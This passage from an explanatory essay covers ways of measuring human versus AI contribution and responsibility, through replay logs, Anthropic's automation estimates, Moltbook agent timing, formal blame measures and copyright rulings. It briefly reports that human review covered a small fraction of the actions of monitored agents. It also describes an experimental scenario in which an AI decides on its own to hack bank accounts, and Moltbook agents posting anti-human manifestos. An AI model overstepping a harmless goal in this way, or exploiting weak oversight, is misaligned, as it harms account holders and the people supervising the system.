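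Many sessions fall in between. When a user looks at four images and then rewrites the prompt, their choice among the images affects the next output only through the words they change. If they add "keep the red hat", the next image may include the hat but lose the rest of the image they chose.

### A log that supports replays

A chat transcript alone seldom answers these questions. A more useful log takes some preparation:

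1. Save the exact model version, the settings, the system prompt if available, and a copy of the files the agent can change.
2. Record every message with its time and its source, which may be the user, the company, a web page or another agent.
3. Keep all outputs, including the rejected ones, and mark which of them the user opened, kept or used as the start of the next round.
4. Save the user's own edits as differences between versions.
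5. List every action the agent takes, and link it to the human message that requested it. Mark actions without such a message as unprompted.
6. Note decisions that people made elsewhere, such as in a meeting.
7. Restore the state just before one of the user's interventions, and let the agent continue many times with the intervention and many times without it.

The last step gives a causal estimate:

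effect of an intervention = average result with it − average result without it

For example, a museum asks an agent to date 400 old photographs. Partway through the agent's 200 steps, the user writes that the stamps on the back show when the prints were made, which may be years after the photographs were taken. The agent dates 92 percent of the photographs correctly on average in twenty replays with this message and 61 percent in twenty without it, so the message raises accuracy by 31 percentage points. Counting events would put the user's share of the work at only half a percent, because the message is one of 201 events.

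Removing a message also changes what comes after it. If the tester stops all user messages at that point, the measured difference includes everything the user would have contributed later. If the tester keeps the later messages, some may make no sense, such as a request to shorten a caption that no longer exists. Having another model play the user solves this but adds that model's own tendencies to the result.

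Agents that act on the outside world are harder to replay. The tester can't undo actions such as sending an email, so they need copies of the systems involved and saved versions of any web pages. The provider must also still offer the same model.

### What companies measure in real sessions

Anthropic has run a test that resembles a replay. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared Claude's proposed next step with the researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic describes its wider findings on AI-assisted research in *When AI builds itself*.

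If "matched" means that both chose the same step, replacing the researcher with Claude at such a point would have changed the direction of the work in 36 percent of cases. But The Next Web also describes the test as measuring whether Claude could pick a better step. In that case, the 64 percent would measure the quality of Claude's choices, and the researcher's influence could be larger or smaller than 36 percent. Under either reading, the comparison ends after one step, while a replay would continue to the final result.

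For ordinary programming, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Counting steps would therefore give an expert a smaller share than a beginner, even if the expert's instructions had more effect on the result.

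Approval is also weak evidence that the user chose what an output contains, because a log can record an output as accepted when nobody has read it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many employees respond by building tools to monitor the agents.

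Large studies of this kind usually have a model read the sessions. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* of January 2026 measured how much autonomy users gave Claude by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. The June 2026 report says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. A transcript can show that a user delegated a task, but not how carefully the user checked the result. The same limit applies to a study that Benzinga reported in August 2026, which found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations.

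### What it means that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

The estimate uses a scale of automation levels. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the post, explains that level 3 is collaboration, level 4 is work that AI leads and level 5 is full autonomy. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so collaboration made up more than 64 percent. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that AI moves from collaborating to leading by making more consequential decisions,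 such as the direction of the research.

Anthropic's own models assigned the ratings. Park notes that outsiders would need a shared method, and a check of the judging model by a third party or by another company's model. The February figure limits how often the judge could have mistaken collaborative work for work led by Claude. If it had made that mistake 5 percent of the time, it would have labeled about 5 percent of the work in February as led by Claude, but Anthropic reported less than 1 percent. This assumes the same judge and the same error rate in both months, but by August more of the work was probably close to the line between collaborating and leading, where a judge is most likely to be wrong.

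Epoch AI, a research organisation, has applied a similar scale to single tasks. It divided AI research into six categories and over sixty tasks, and gave each task a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Ratings by task are easier to check than a company-wide percentage, because an expert can dispute one rating without recalculating the rest. The levels only rank the degree of automation, so averaging them would assume that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

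Other figures for the same company are much higher. Wilmers and colleagues found that in August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, which would make the agents' share 86 percent. According to Globaia, the evaluation organisation METR made an uncertain guess that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress, mainly by assisting researchers. Both figures are compatible with Claude leading 26 percent of the work, because each percentage has a different total and a different baseline. For example, an assistant that saves a researcher weeks contributes to the speed-up even if the researcher leads all the work.

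Outsiders can check little of this so far. METR's evaluators had extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor measures such as the 26 percent.

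People also see few of the steps behind such figures. Park reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most used internal platform. Automatic monitoring covered all the agents' actions, while people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

In one Anthropic experiment, agents did 800 hours of alignment research within five days. They had to train a strong model with the help of a weaker one, and they closed 97 percent of a performance gap, compared with the 23 percent that two human researchers had closed in a week. People presumably influenced those 800 hours mostly by choosing the problem, the starting instructions and the score. If the score automatically selects one of a thousand attempts, the person who designed it has contributed up to 10 bits of selection without looking at any attempt.

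### Moltbook

A company can read its own logs, but researchers studying Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had to infer how much people were directing the agents from what the agents posted. Agents there founded a religion and wrote manifestos against humanity, and many observers took this for behaviour that arose among the agents themselves.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from human prompting by the timing of their posts. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore calculated a coefficient of variation for each agent:

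CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 percent were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

These thresholds can misclassify agents that nobody prompted. If an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability p each time, its expected CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its wake-ups has a CoV of 0.71 and counts as unclear. To count as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three quarters of them. Outages can raise the CoV even more. A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours. If the calculation includes that break, an agent with nine gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 has a CoV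 of 1.5 and counts as human-influenced, even though it posted on schedule whenever the site was online.

Li's other evidence gives the labels limited support. Promotional wording and the owners' Twitter profiles should also have revealed human involvement, but neither was significantly associated with timing. Li concludes that the measures capture different kinds of influence. The results could equally mean that one or more of the measures doesn't detect human influence.

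That left the shutdown as the main test, and the paper gives two conflicting accounts of it. In one, all agents needed a person to log them in again, and the human-influenced ones returned first, with irregular timing in 87.7 percent of the agents posting in the first six hours. In the other, the autonomous agents needed no help and resumed before people came back.

Li also looked for the first post on each of six viral themes, and none came from a clearly autonomous agent. Three came from accounts with irregular timing and one from an account in the middle range, but Li could not classify the originators of the other two by timing. One of those two themes was agents' talk of "my human", a phrase in the instructions that the platform gave every agent, so it resembles a habit that comes from a system prompt.

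Regular timing doesn't rule out human direction either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people on Moltbook write configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner could write "argue that machines should rule" in this file once, and the agent could then post that opinion every four hours for weeks. Li's method would classify the agent as autonomous. Removing the sentence and running the agent again would show whether the sentence caused the posts, but only the owner can do that.

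To see how far into a thread human influence persists, Li studied 267 threads in which agents replied to replies. The features of the opening post faded with a half-life of 0.58 levels of replies in threads started by human-influenced agents, and 0.72 in threads started by autonomous ones. At those rates, about 30 and 38 percent would remain after one level. Because the features faded quickly in both kinds of thread, the fading seems to result mainly from how these agents converse.

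### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

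On a scale of automation levels, the early work would probably count as collaboration and the final work as Claude-led. A single level for the whole project would hide that change, and an average would depend on whether one weighted the phases by hours, steps or importance.

Counting lines works no better, because the human share depends on how long the proof is. The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A 76,000-line proof of the same theorem followed on November 25, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). If a person had written 1,000 lines of each version, the human share would be 0.006 percent for the long one and 1.3 percent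 for the short one.

Asking what would have happened without the user or without the model raises the same problem as instructions that work only together. If neither Alpöge nor Claude could have found the proof alone, each gets 100 percent of the credit when measured by removal and 50 percent when measured by Shapley values. Any pair who needed each other would get the same figures, whether one of them contributed a single remark or a year of work.

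A tester could learn more about particular pieces of guidance from replays. Because a computer can check the proof, the tester could apply Pass's measure for checkable results to a given hint from Alpöge. If the typical run with the hint succeeds and most runs without it still fail after 1,000 times as much computation, the hint is worth at least 10 bits. The tester would need the original version of Claude, with no access to the published proof, and the budget to repeat a very hard mathematical search many times.

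## From a causal share to a judgment of responsibility

A replay can estimate how much difference a person made to a result. Researchers have proposed several such measures for decisions that people share with machines, and some call theirs "responsibility". In everyday use that word also covers duty, blame and liability, so readers can easily mistake the number for a moral or legal judgment.

### Responsibility as remaining uncertainty

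Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, set out to measure causal responsibility, by which they mean a person's actual contribution to outcomes. They distinguish it from role responsibility (the duties someone has been given), legal liability and moral responsibility. Let Z be the outcome and Y everything the machine measured, calculated and recommended. Then

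responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H is entropy, the measure of unpredictability used earlier for answers that are categories. H(Z) is how unpredictable the outcomes are over many cases, and H(Z | Y) is how unpredictable they remain to someone who knows Y. Under the model's assumption that nothing else adds noise, the remaining uncertainty must come from the human. The human's share is 1 if the outcomes are independent of the machine and 0 if the machine's variables determine them.

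Suppose a bank clerk approves or blocks payments after a program has recommended one or the other. Half of all payments end up blocked, and the clerk departs from the program's advice 10 percent of the time in both directions. H(Z) is then 1 bit. Once the advice is known, the outcome follows it with a probability of 90 percent, so

H(Z | Y) = −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

The clerk's share is 47 percent, even though the clerk followed the machine's advice nine times out of ten, because entropy rises steeply when rare exceptions become slightly more common. A clerk who departed from the advice in 1 percent of cases would have a share of 8 percent.

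The reason a clerk departs from the advice doesn't affect the result. If the clerk always meant to follow the advice but hit the wrong key 10 percent of the time, the clerk's share would still be 47 percent. A clerk who ignored the program and tossed a coin would get 100 percent. A clerk who examined every payment and always agreed with the program would get 0, the same as one who followed it without looking.

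Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to an operator. They assumed an ideally rational operator who knows how reliable the machine is. The operator's share then depends mainly on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets. If the machine is more than twice as good at this as the operator, the share falls below 20 percent, and if it is more than three times as good, the share is close to 0. When the two are equally good, the share is 40 to 60 percent if both are accurate and 60 to 80 percent if both are poor, because a poor machine's advice adds little even to a poor operator's judgment.

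If the operator and the machine's designers weigh the cost of hitting a non-target very differently, a rational operator relies less on the machine. The operator's share can then rise from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, even with a machine three times as good. In this model, it makes no difference whether the operator has to authorise each engagement or can only stop it. Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a human "in the loop" does not guarantee that the human has much influence.

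*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) also tested the responsibility model on people, who classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. Both their measured share of responsibility and the share they felt they had were lower when the system was better and higher when they were better at the task themselves. They judged their own contribution quite accurately, mostly by judging how good the system was.

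The formula suits cases where a machine advises and a person decides. With a chatbot, the person influences the machine first. If a user publishes a model's draft unchanged, the draft fully determines the published text, so the user's share would be 0 however detailed the prompt was. The human contribution ratio has the opposite bias, because leftover randomness lowers the user's share.

### One past decision

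Entropy describes many cases, but an inquiry after an accident has only one. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, added two measures for this situation. One of them estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person:

information share = D(all, machine) / [D(all, machine) + D(all, own)]

Here "all" is the probability estimate a rational person would form from everything known at the time, "machine" is the estimate from the machine's information alone, and "own" is the estimate from the person's own observations alone. D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical estimates and 1 for estimates with no overlap.

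Their numerical example concerns an abstract alarm, but it works equally well for the bank clerk. One in five of the payments is fraudulent. The program flags a payment, which on its own would make fraud 72 percent likely. The clerk's check on its own would put the probability at 1 percent. Together, the two sources give 8 percent. This combined estimate lies at a distance of 0.58 from the program's estimate and 0.16 from the clerk's, so the clerk supplied 79 percent of the information (calculated before rounding).

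The other measure rates the choice itself. If U is the expected payoff of an option, then

reasonableness = e^U(chosen option) / e^U(best option)

In the example, a correct decision earns 10 points, blocking an honest payment loses 10, and letting a fraud through loses 20. The payment has an 8 percent chance of being fraudulent, so approving it has an expected payoff of 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6, and blocking it has 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4. The clerk approves it, which has a reasonableness of 1, and the payment turns out to be fraudulent. The clerk made the best choice available, despite having supplied most of the information behind a wrong decision.

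The score for the worse option means little because it depends on the unit used for the payoffs. Blocking the payment scores e⁻¹⁶, or practically 0. If the bank used units ten times as large, the payoffs would be 0.76 and −0.84, and the same choice would score e⁻¹·⁶, or 20 percent.

Douer and Meyer suggest applying the measures to the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The bank's chief executive resigned. Whether it was unreasonable to ignore the warning depends partly on how many earlier warnings had been false alarms.

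### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Computer scientists who study causation start from a different question, namely how close an outcome came to depending on one party's act. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

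This definition separates two cases that Shapley values treat alike. In the earlier example, two instructions in a prompt each had a Shapley value of ½, whether the capitals required both instructions or either one was enough. Each instruction's degree of responsibility is 1 when both are required and ½ when either is enough. Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1 (in the 6–5 vote they add up to 6), so we can't find the model's degree by subtracting the user's from 1.

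Chockler and Halpern define an agent's blame as the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations it considered possible. In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10.

Nobody else had to act differently for the decision of the harbour office that printed a poem with the wrong light signal to matter, so the office's responsibility for the error in the guide is 1. If the office believed that a model gets such details wrong 5 percent of the time, its blame is 0.05. If it should have known that the figure was 50 percent, its blame by that standard is 0.5. Chockler and Halpern give the similar case of a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. The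 doctor's blame is 0 if judged by what the doctor believed about the drug, but high if judged by the medical literature. The formula can be used with either set of beliefs, and a court has to decide which one applies.

Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, both of which seem necessary for moral judgments. Later work adds intention. A footnote in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, describes blame in the psychologist Weiner's sense as roughly blameworthiness plus intention.

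Courts do not always divide damages by degree either. If two people's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it, each thrower has a degree of ½. Under a common principle of American tort law, the owner can still recover the full $100 from one thrower if the other has no money.

### Adding what each party should have done

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, build the expected standard of conduct into the calculation. For a choice a and an alternative a′, they define

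blameworthiness = max[0, P(bad outcome | a) − P(bad outcome | a′)]

and allow a discount if the choice saves time or money. In their main case, a program looks at chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. It decides alone when it is confident and asks a doctor when it is not, and the alternative is to have the doctor decide every case.

When the program confidently calls a pneumonia patient's X-ray normal, the framework classifies the error by whether the doctor, working alone, would have made the same mistake. If the doctor would have caught the pneumonia, the error was avoidable, and the program and whoever designed the rule for passing cases to the doctor are responsible. If the doctor would also have missed it, the error was inevitable, but the program and the designer are still responsible because the program should have passed the case to the doctor. The doctor is responsible only for errors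 in cases the program did pass along.

| Errors | Would the doctor alone have erred? | Did the program ask for help? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | no | no | program and designer of the rule |
| 83 | yes | no | program and designer of the rule |
| 2 | yes | yes | doctor |

A purely causal count would attribute 73 of the 158 errors, or 46 percent, to the decision not to ask, since the other 85 would have happened anyway. The framework attributes 156 of the 158, or 99 percent, to the program and the designer. The difference comes entirely from the duty to ask for help, which Qi and colleagues chose as a standard for responsible AI and did not measure.

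The experiment also used a stronger image-recognition program in place of a doctor, so the counts compare two programs. Under the framework, the doctor is responsible for the two flagged errors whether or not the diagnosis was reasonable. Douer and Meyer's second measure would have taken reasonableness into account. The list of responsible parties omits the hospital that chose to use the system, although the overall blameworthiness score compares that choice with its alternative.

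### A small share of the content and all of the purpose

Suppose a user types "Write an email that will frighten pensioners into sending me their bank passwords", and a model returns 300 persuasive words. The human contribution ratio might be 30 percent. Another user pastes in a finished email of the same kind and asks the model only to correct the spelling, which might give a ratio of 90 percent. Hardly anyone would blame the second user three times as much. Both wanted the money, and the model's larger share of the wording does not excuse the first user.

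A user with a high ratio may also bear little responsibility. A human assistant who pastes in a letter in a language they cannot read and asks for a translation may get a very high ratio. If the letter turns out to be libellous, the assistant supplied nearly all of the content but had no part in its purpose, and perhaps could not have foreseen the harm.

Duties and the power to prevent harm also make responsibility harder to judge. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault, gives an example. An author emails an unpublished novel to a few friends, having forgotten the publisher's advice to consider links that don't allow downloads. One friend, an editor, uploads the file to an AI system and asks it to write feedback. The AI company trains its model on users' uploads unless they opt out, and a later version of the model reproduces key passages.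 The publisher then cancels the author's $100,000 book deal.

The friend wrote none of the leaked text and did not intend the leak, but could have written the feedback personally or opted out. The company did not intend its model to repeat the passages either, but it could have asked for explicit consent, and people widely expected it to respect the copyright in what they uploaded. A jury has to weigh these facts, and measuring how much the friend's prompt influenced the leaked passages would not settle any of them.

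Measures of control still matter as evidence, because it is hard to justify blaming people for something they could not affect. Douer and Meyer treat the ability to control a system as a necessary condition for responsibility. They warn that operators can otherwise become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a machine's failure although they contributed little to it. A share close to 0 over thousands of decisions is a good reason to ask whether the operator could have intervened at all.

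The causal share cannot answer that question alone, since the careful clerk who always agreed with the program also had a share of 0. An investigator could tell the two kinds of clerk apart by planting some wrong recommendations and counting how many the clerk catches. For the email to the pensioners, the relevant test is whether the model would have written it without the request. Presumably it would not have, so the user's request was decisive even though the user did not write most of the wording.

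### How people divide blame

Experiments show that people, too, distinguish between making a difference to an outcome and deserving blame for it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user orders the system to make money by hacking. In another, the user asks it only to make money, and the system decides to hack. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100.

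When the user ordered the hacking, the average blame rating was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI, although the AI carried it out. Participants blamed the user almost twice as much, but their estimates of how likely the loss would have been without each party's contribution did not differ detectably. When the user had only a harmless goal, the average ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. These ratings hardly changed in a version where the AI also chose the goal.

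Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI instructed a person. The table gives the average blame for the one who gives the instruction and the one who does the hacking:

| | Hacking ordered: instructor | Hacking ordered: hacker | Harmless goal only: instructor | Harmless goal only: hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person instructs AI | 87 | 47 | 50 | 74 |
| AI instructs person | 57 | 87 | 26 | 94 |

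In every position, a person received more blame than an AI that did the same thing. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to refuse.

The ratings also depended on how the AI system was described. In another version, participants read that it consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. For a user with a harmless goal, the average blame fell from 50 to 28 and the causal rating from 51 to 25. The user had done nothing different, and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. Adding a careless developer to the story also lowered the user's ratings. A company could therefore make its users look less responsible by describing its product as a chain of separate components. Participants rated short fictional stories about one kind of crime, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other cases.

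### Less credit, but no less blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that people who use generative AI can more easily deserve blame for harmful results than credit for good ones, because carelessness is enough for blame, whereas credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice. Someone who publishes an article written by a model can be fully to blame if it is false, but may deserve little credit if it is excellent and took only a one-sentence request. They expect this asymmetry to produce "achievement gaps", good results that nobody can claim as an achievement.

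Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested the idea on 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about a character called Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin wrote the post without AI, with a standard language model, or with one trained further on Robin's own earlier writing. The post turns out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

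Compared with writing unaided, using the standard model lowered Robin's credit by 19 points in the United Kingdom, 25 in the United States and 12 in China. A programming error made the comparison impossible in Singapore. Using the model did not significantly lower blame in any of the other three countries, and it raised blame by 11 points in the United Kingdom.

Participants in all four countries also gave more blame for the bad post than credit for the good one. Earp and colleagues are cautious about this comparison because 70 points of blame may not equal 70 points of credit. The changes within each scale are better evidence because they avoid this problem. They also show that one causal share could not reproduce these judgments, since Robin's contribution was the same whether the post helped or harmed, but in the United Kingdom the use of AI lowered credit and raised blame.

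The personalised model restored most of the lost credit. In three of the countries, Robin received 14 to 18 points more credit for the useful post when using the personalised model than when using the standard one. The 5-point difference in China was not significant. The human contribution ratio would not measure this kind of contribution, because Robin's years of earlier writing are in the model and not in the prompt.

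The result on blame is partly due to how the story is written. Robin only skims the post in every version, so participants could blame Robin for carelessness with or without AI. If Robin had checked every claim and missed one well-hidden error, using a model might have affected the blame differently.

### Perceived authorship and the feeling of control

According to Cao's *What Makes Creation Human* (2026), Formosa and colleagues (2025) found that people attribute less authorship and responsibility to a creator as outside help increases, and that this does not depend entirely on whether the helper is a person or an AI. Wording also affects these judgments, as it did with the hacking stories. In work by Epstein and colleagues (2020), which Cao also describes, calling the AI an "agent" moved some credit and responsibility from the artist to the technology's developers, even when the artist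 had made the final selection.

Creators' own feelings are another possible measure. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a tool that shows users a model's assumptions before it generates an image, story or video. For a request about a cat's party, it might list a patio that the user never mentioned. Users can correct these assumptions, answer multiple-choice questions about open points, or leave a choice to the model.

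Eight colleagues tried the tool and rated its effect on a scale from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), where 3 meant no change. Average ratings were 4.09 for sense of agency, 3.89 for control, 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship, meaning willingness to claim public credit. One participant, who had chosen from the tool's options at every step, was no longer sure the result was what they had originally wanted. Another felt like the author regardless of the tool.

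With so few participants and no control group, the averages are only suggestive. But the difference between control and authorship fits the earlier image-steering experiment, in which people gained control while specifying less of the picture. Wang and Pushkarna also caution that people's sense of agency does not reliably reflect what they contributed. The participants in Douer and Meyer's experiment judged their contribution well, but they had a narrow classification task and could see how good the system was, whereas someone making a picture has no comparable measure.

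### Meaningful human control in creative work

The idea of meaningful human control became prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics wanted a person to do more than press a button. Its standard version has two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, which philosophers call tracking, and its behaviour must be traceable to an identifiable person who understands the system and their own role in it.

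Cao applies this to creative work and argues that tracking needs to change. If a user asks for a cat in boots and gets one, the system has followed the request, but its default style may have determined nearly everything about how the picture looks. Creators also often have no fixed intention for a system to follow, which is a problem for steerability tests with fixed goals too.

Cao therefore proposes four conditions, called dynamic-reflexive tracking. The creator's reasons must be able to develop during the work. The creator must consider these changes and accept or reject them, so that the system doesn't shape the creator's taste unnoticed. The new reasons must alter what happens next. Finally, the creator must be able to reject the system's direction and start one that it did not offer. By this standard, a person who has a model do all the drawing can still be in control, while someone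 who clicks "regenerate" a hundred times may not be. Cao does not regard the conditions as sufficient for authorship.

The paper offers creators questions to ask themselves, such as which impressive output they would reject and why, but no way to score the answers. Researchers could test two of the conditions with replays. To see whether a creator's reasons altered the work, they could remove one of the creator's objections and check whether later versions differ. To see whether a creator can really change direction, they could measure how often the model returns to its default after an objection, as early GPT models did with rhyme. Logs cannot show whether the creator thought about a change before accepting it. Researchers would have to ask the creator, preferably during the work, before the finished piece suggests a reason the creator did not have at the time.

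## What courts and copyright offices have counted as control

Copyright offices and courts usually judge a single output, based on whatever evidence the parties bring. They have mostly dealt with whether prompting makes a user the author of an output, and whether the user or the company is liable for an output that breaks the law.

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. Anyone may paint a cat reading a newspaper, but copying someone else's painting of one requires permission. A user can therefore claim copyright in an output only if they determined some of its expression, such as the wording of a story or the composition of a picture.

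### The US Copyright Office on prompts

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to be authors of the output. The Office reasoned that the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, that the same prompt can produce different outputs, and that a user who keeps revising a prompt is only "re-rolling" the dice. Courts are free to disagree with the Office's conclusion.

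The Office relied on older disputes over works that one party had ordered from another. In one, an organisation commissioned a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions. The courts held that the artist was an author, and that the commission and suggestions were not enough to make the organisation an author too. In another, a man had a printer rescale and print a collection of maps. He was the author because his directions were so specific that they left the printer only simple transcription to do. The Office considers prompting more like commissioning the sculpture.

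Surprisal can measure part of the difference between these cases, since a pasted draft makes the output far more predictable than a title does. But a song the model has memorised is also predictable from its title, so a tester would also have to check that the expression was in the prompt.

The Office registers the parts of an output that a person created and excludes the rest, so it needs to know who determined which elements. A percentage for the whole output would be of limited use for this.

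### Gaps in the prompt

To illustrate how models fill gaps, the Office gave an image generator a long prompt for a photo of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt also specified lighting, focus and weather. It did not mention the cat's breed, pose, expression or clothing under the robe, so the model supplied them. The model also added a human hand holding the newspaper, which was not in the prompt.

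A measurable version of the claim is that the prompt makes little difference to most of the expressive elements in the picture. Suppose a tester generates 100 images from the full prompt and 100 from the bare request "a photo of a cat", then counts how many images contain each element. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Element | Full prompt | Bare request | Difference |
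|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe in the cat's mouth | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| Soft light | 90 | 65 | 25 |
| Grey tabby fur | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| Human hand holding a newspaper | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The prompt accounts for the pipe but hardly for the fur. It also accounts for the hand, which the user did not choose and which appears only because the user wanted a newspaper. The differences therefore measure influence, and the tester still has to compare them with what the user asked for.

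The count also can't separate ideas from expression. A cat smoking a pipe is probably just an idea, while the shape of this particular pipe and its place in the picture are expression. The human contribution ratio has the same limit, because it treats naming the subject the same way as writing a sentence that appears in the output.

Critics of the Office's view reply that no author determines everything. In 1884, the US Supreme Court considered whether a photograph could have an author or was only the product of a machine, and it found authorship in the photographer's choices of pose, costume, accessories and expression. In *Feist* (1991), the Court added that even a slight amount of creativity is enough. The critics conclude that a user who has determined a few expressive elements should get protection for them, no matter how many others the model supplied.

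The Office accepts that an author can use a machine as a tool, but it distinguishes prompting from photography because a photographer chooses the angle and exposure directly, while a prompt leaves the system to determine how the request is carried out. Element counts could measure how much the system determines in a given case, but they can't establish how much an author may leave to it.

Some image generators also rewrite prompts before using them. Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, notes the Office's view that this makes the user's lack of control even clearer. If the log contains only the rewritten prompt, a tester measuring the user's control will wrongly credit the user with details the rewriting program added.

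According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Office said its conclusion might need to change if prompts came to control the expression closely enough. Steerability tests could show whether they do, but someone would have to run them on the image models of late 2026.

### Different outputs from the same prompt

The Copyright Office tried generative AI systems itself and found that identical prompts can produce different outputs. It took this as a further sign that users lack control (HHR Art Law, *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI*, 2025).

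The corresponding measurement is the chance share of a particular feature. If a user asks for a red robe and gets one in all 100 images, the user may well control the robe's colour even though the background changes every time.

The chance share also depends on a technical setting that has little to do with authorship. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that Midjourney, an image generator, lets users set the seed that determines an image's starting noise. With the same seed and prompt, users get nearly identical images. If variation between outputs were good evidence against authorship, typing "123" as the seed would strengthen a user's claim, even though the user can't predict what image it will produce.

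Low variation can also come from a strong default, as with the model that nearly always wrote the same lighthouse quatrain. To distinguish a default from the user's control, the tester has to both repeat the prompt and change it. The user controls an element if it stays the same in repeats and changes as requested. If it stays the same whatever the user requests, it is a default the user can't override. If it varies between repeats, the user has at most made some versions more likely.

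Commenters pointed out that human artists use chance too. Jackson Pollock could not predict where every drop of paint would land, and a wildlife photographer cannot control where an animal stands. The Office answered that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and the placement of the paint, and carried out those choices with his own movements. It added that the issue is how much control a person has, not how predictable the result is. That answer is reasonable, but it weakens the argument that users lack control because identical prompts produce different outputs. Repeating a prompt measures only how unpredictable the output is.

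### 624 prompts

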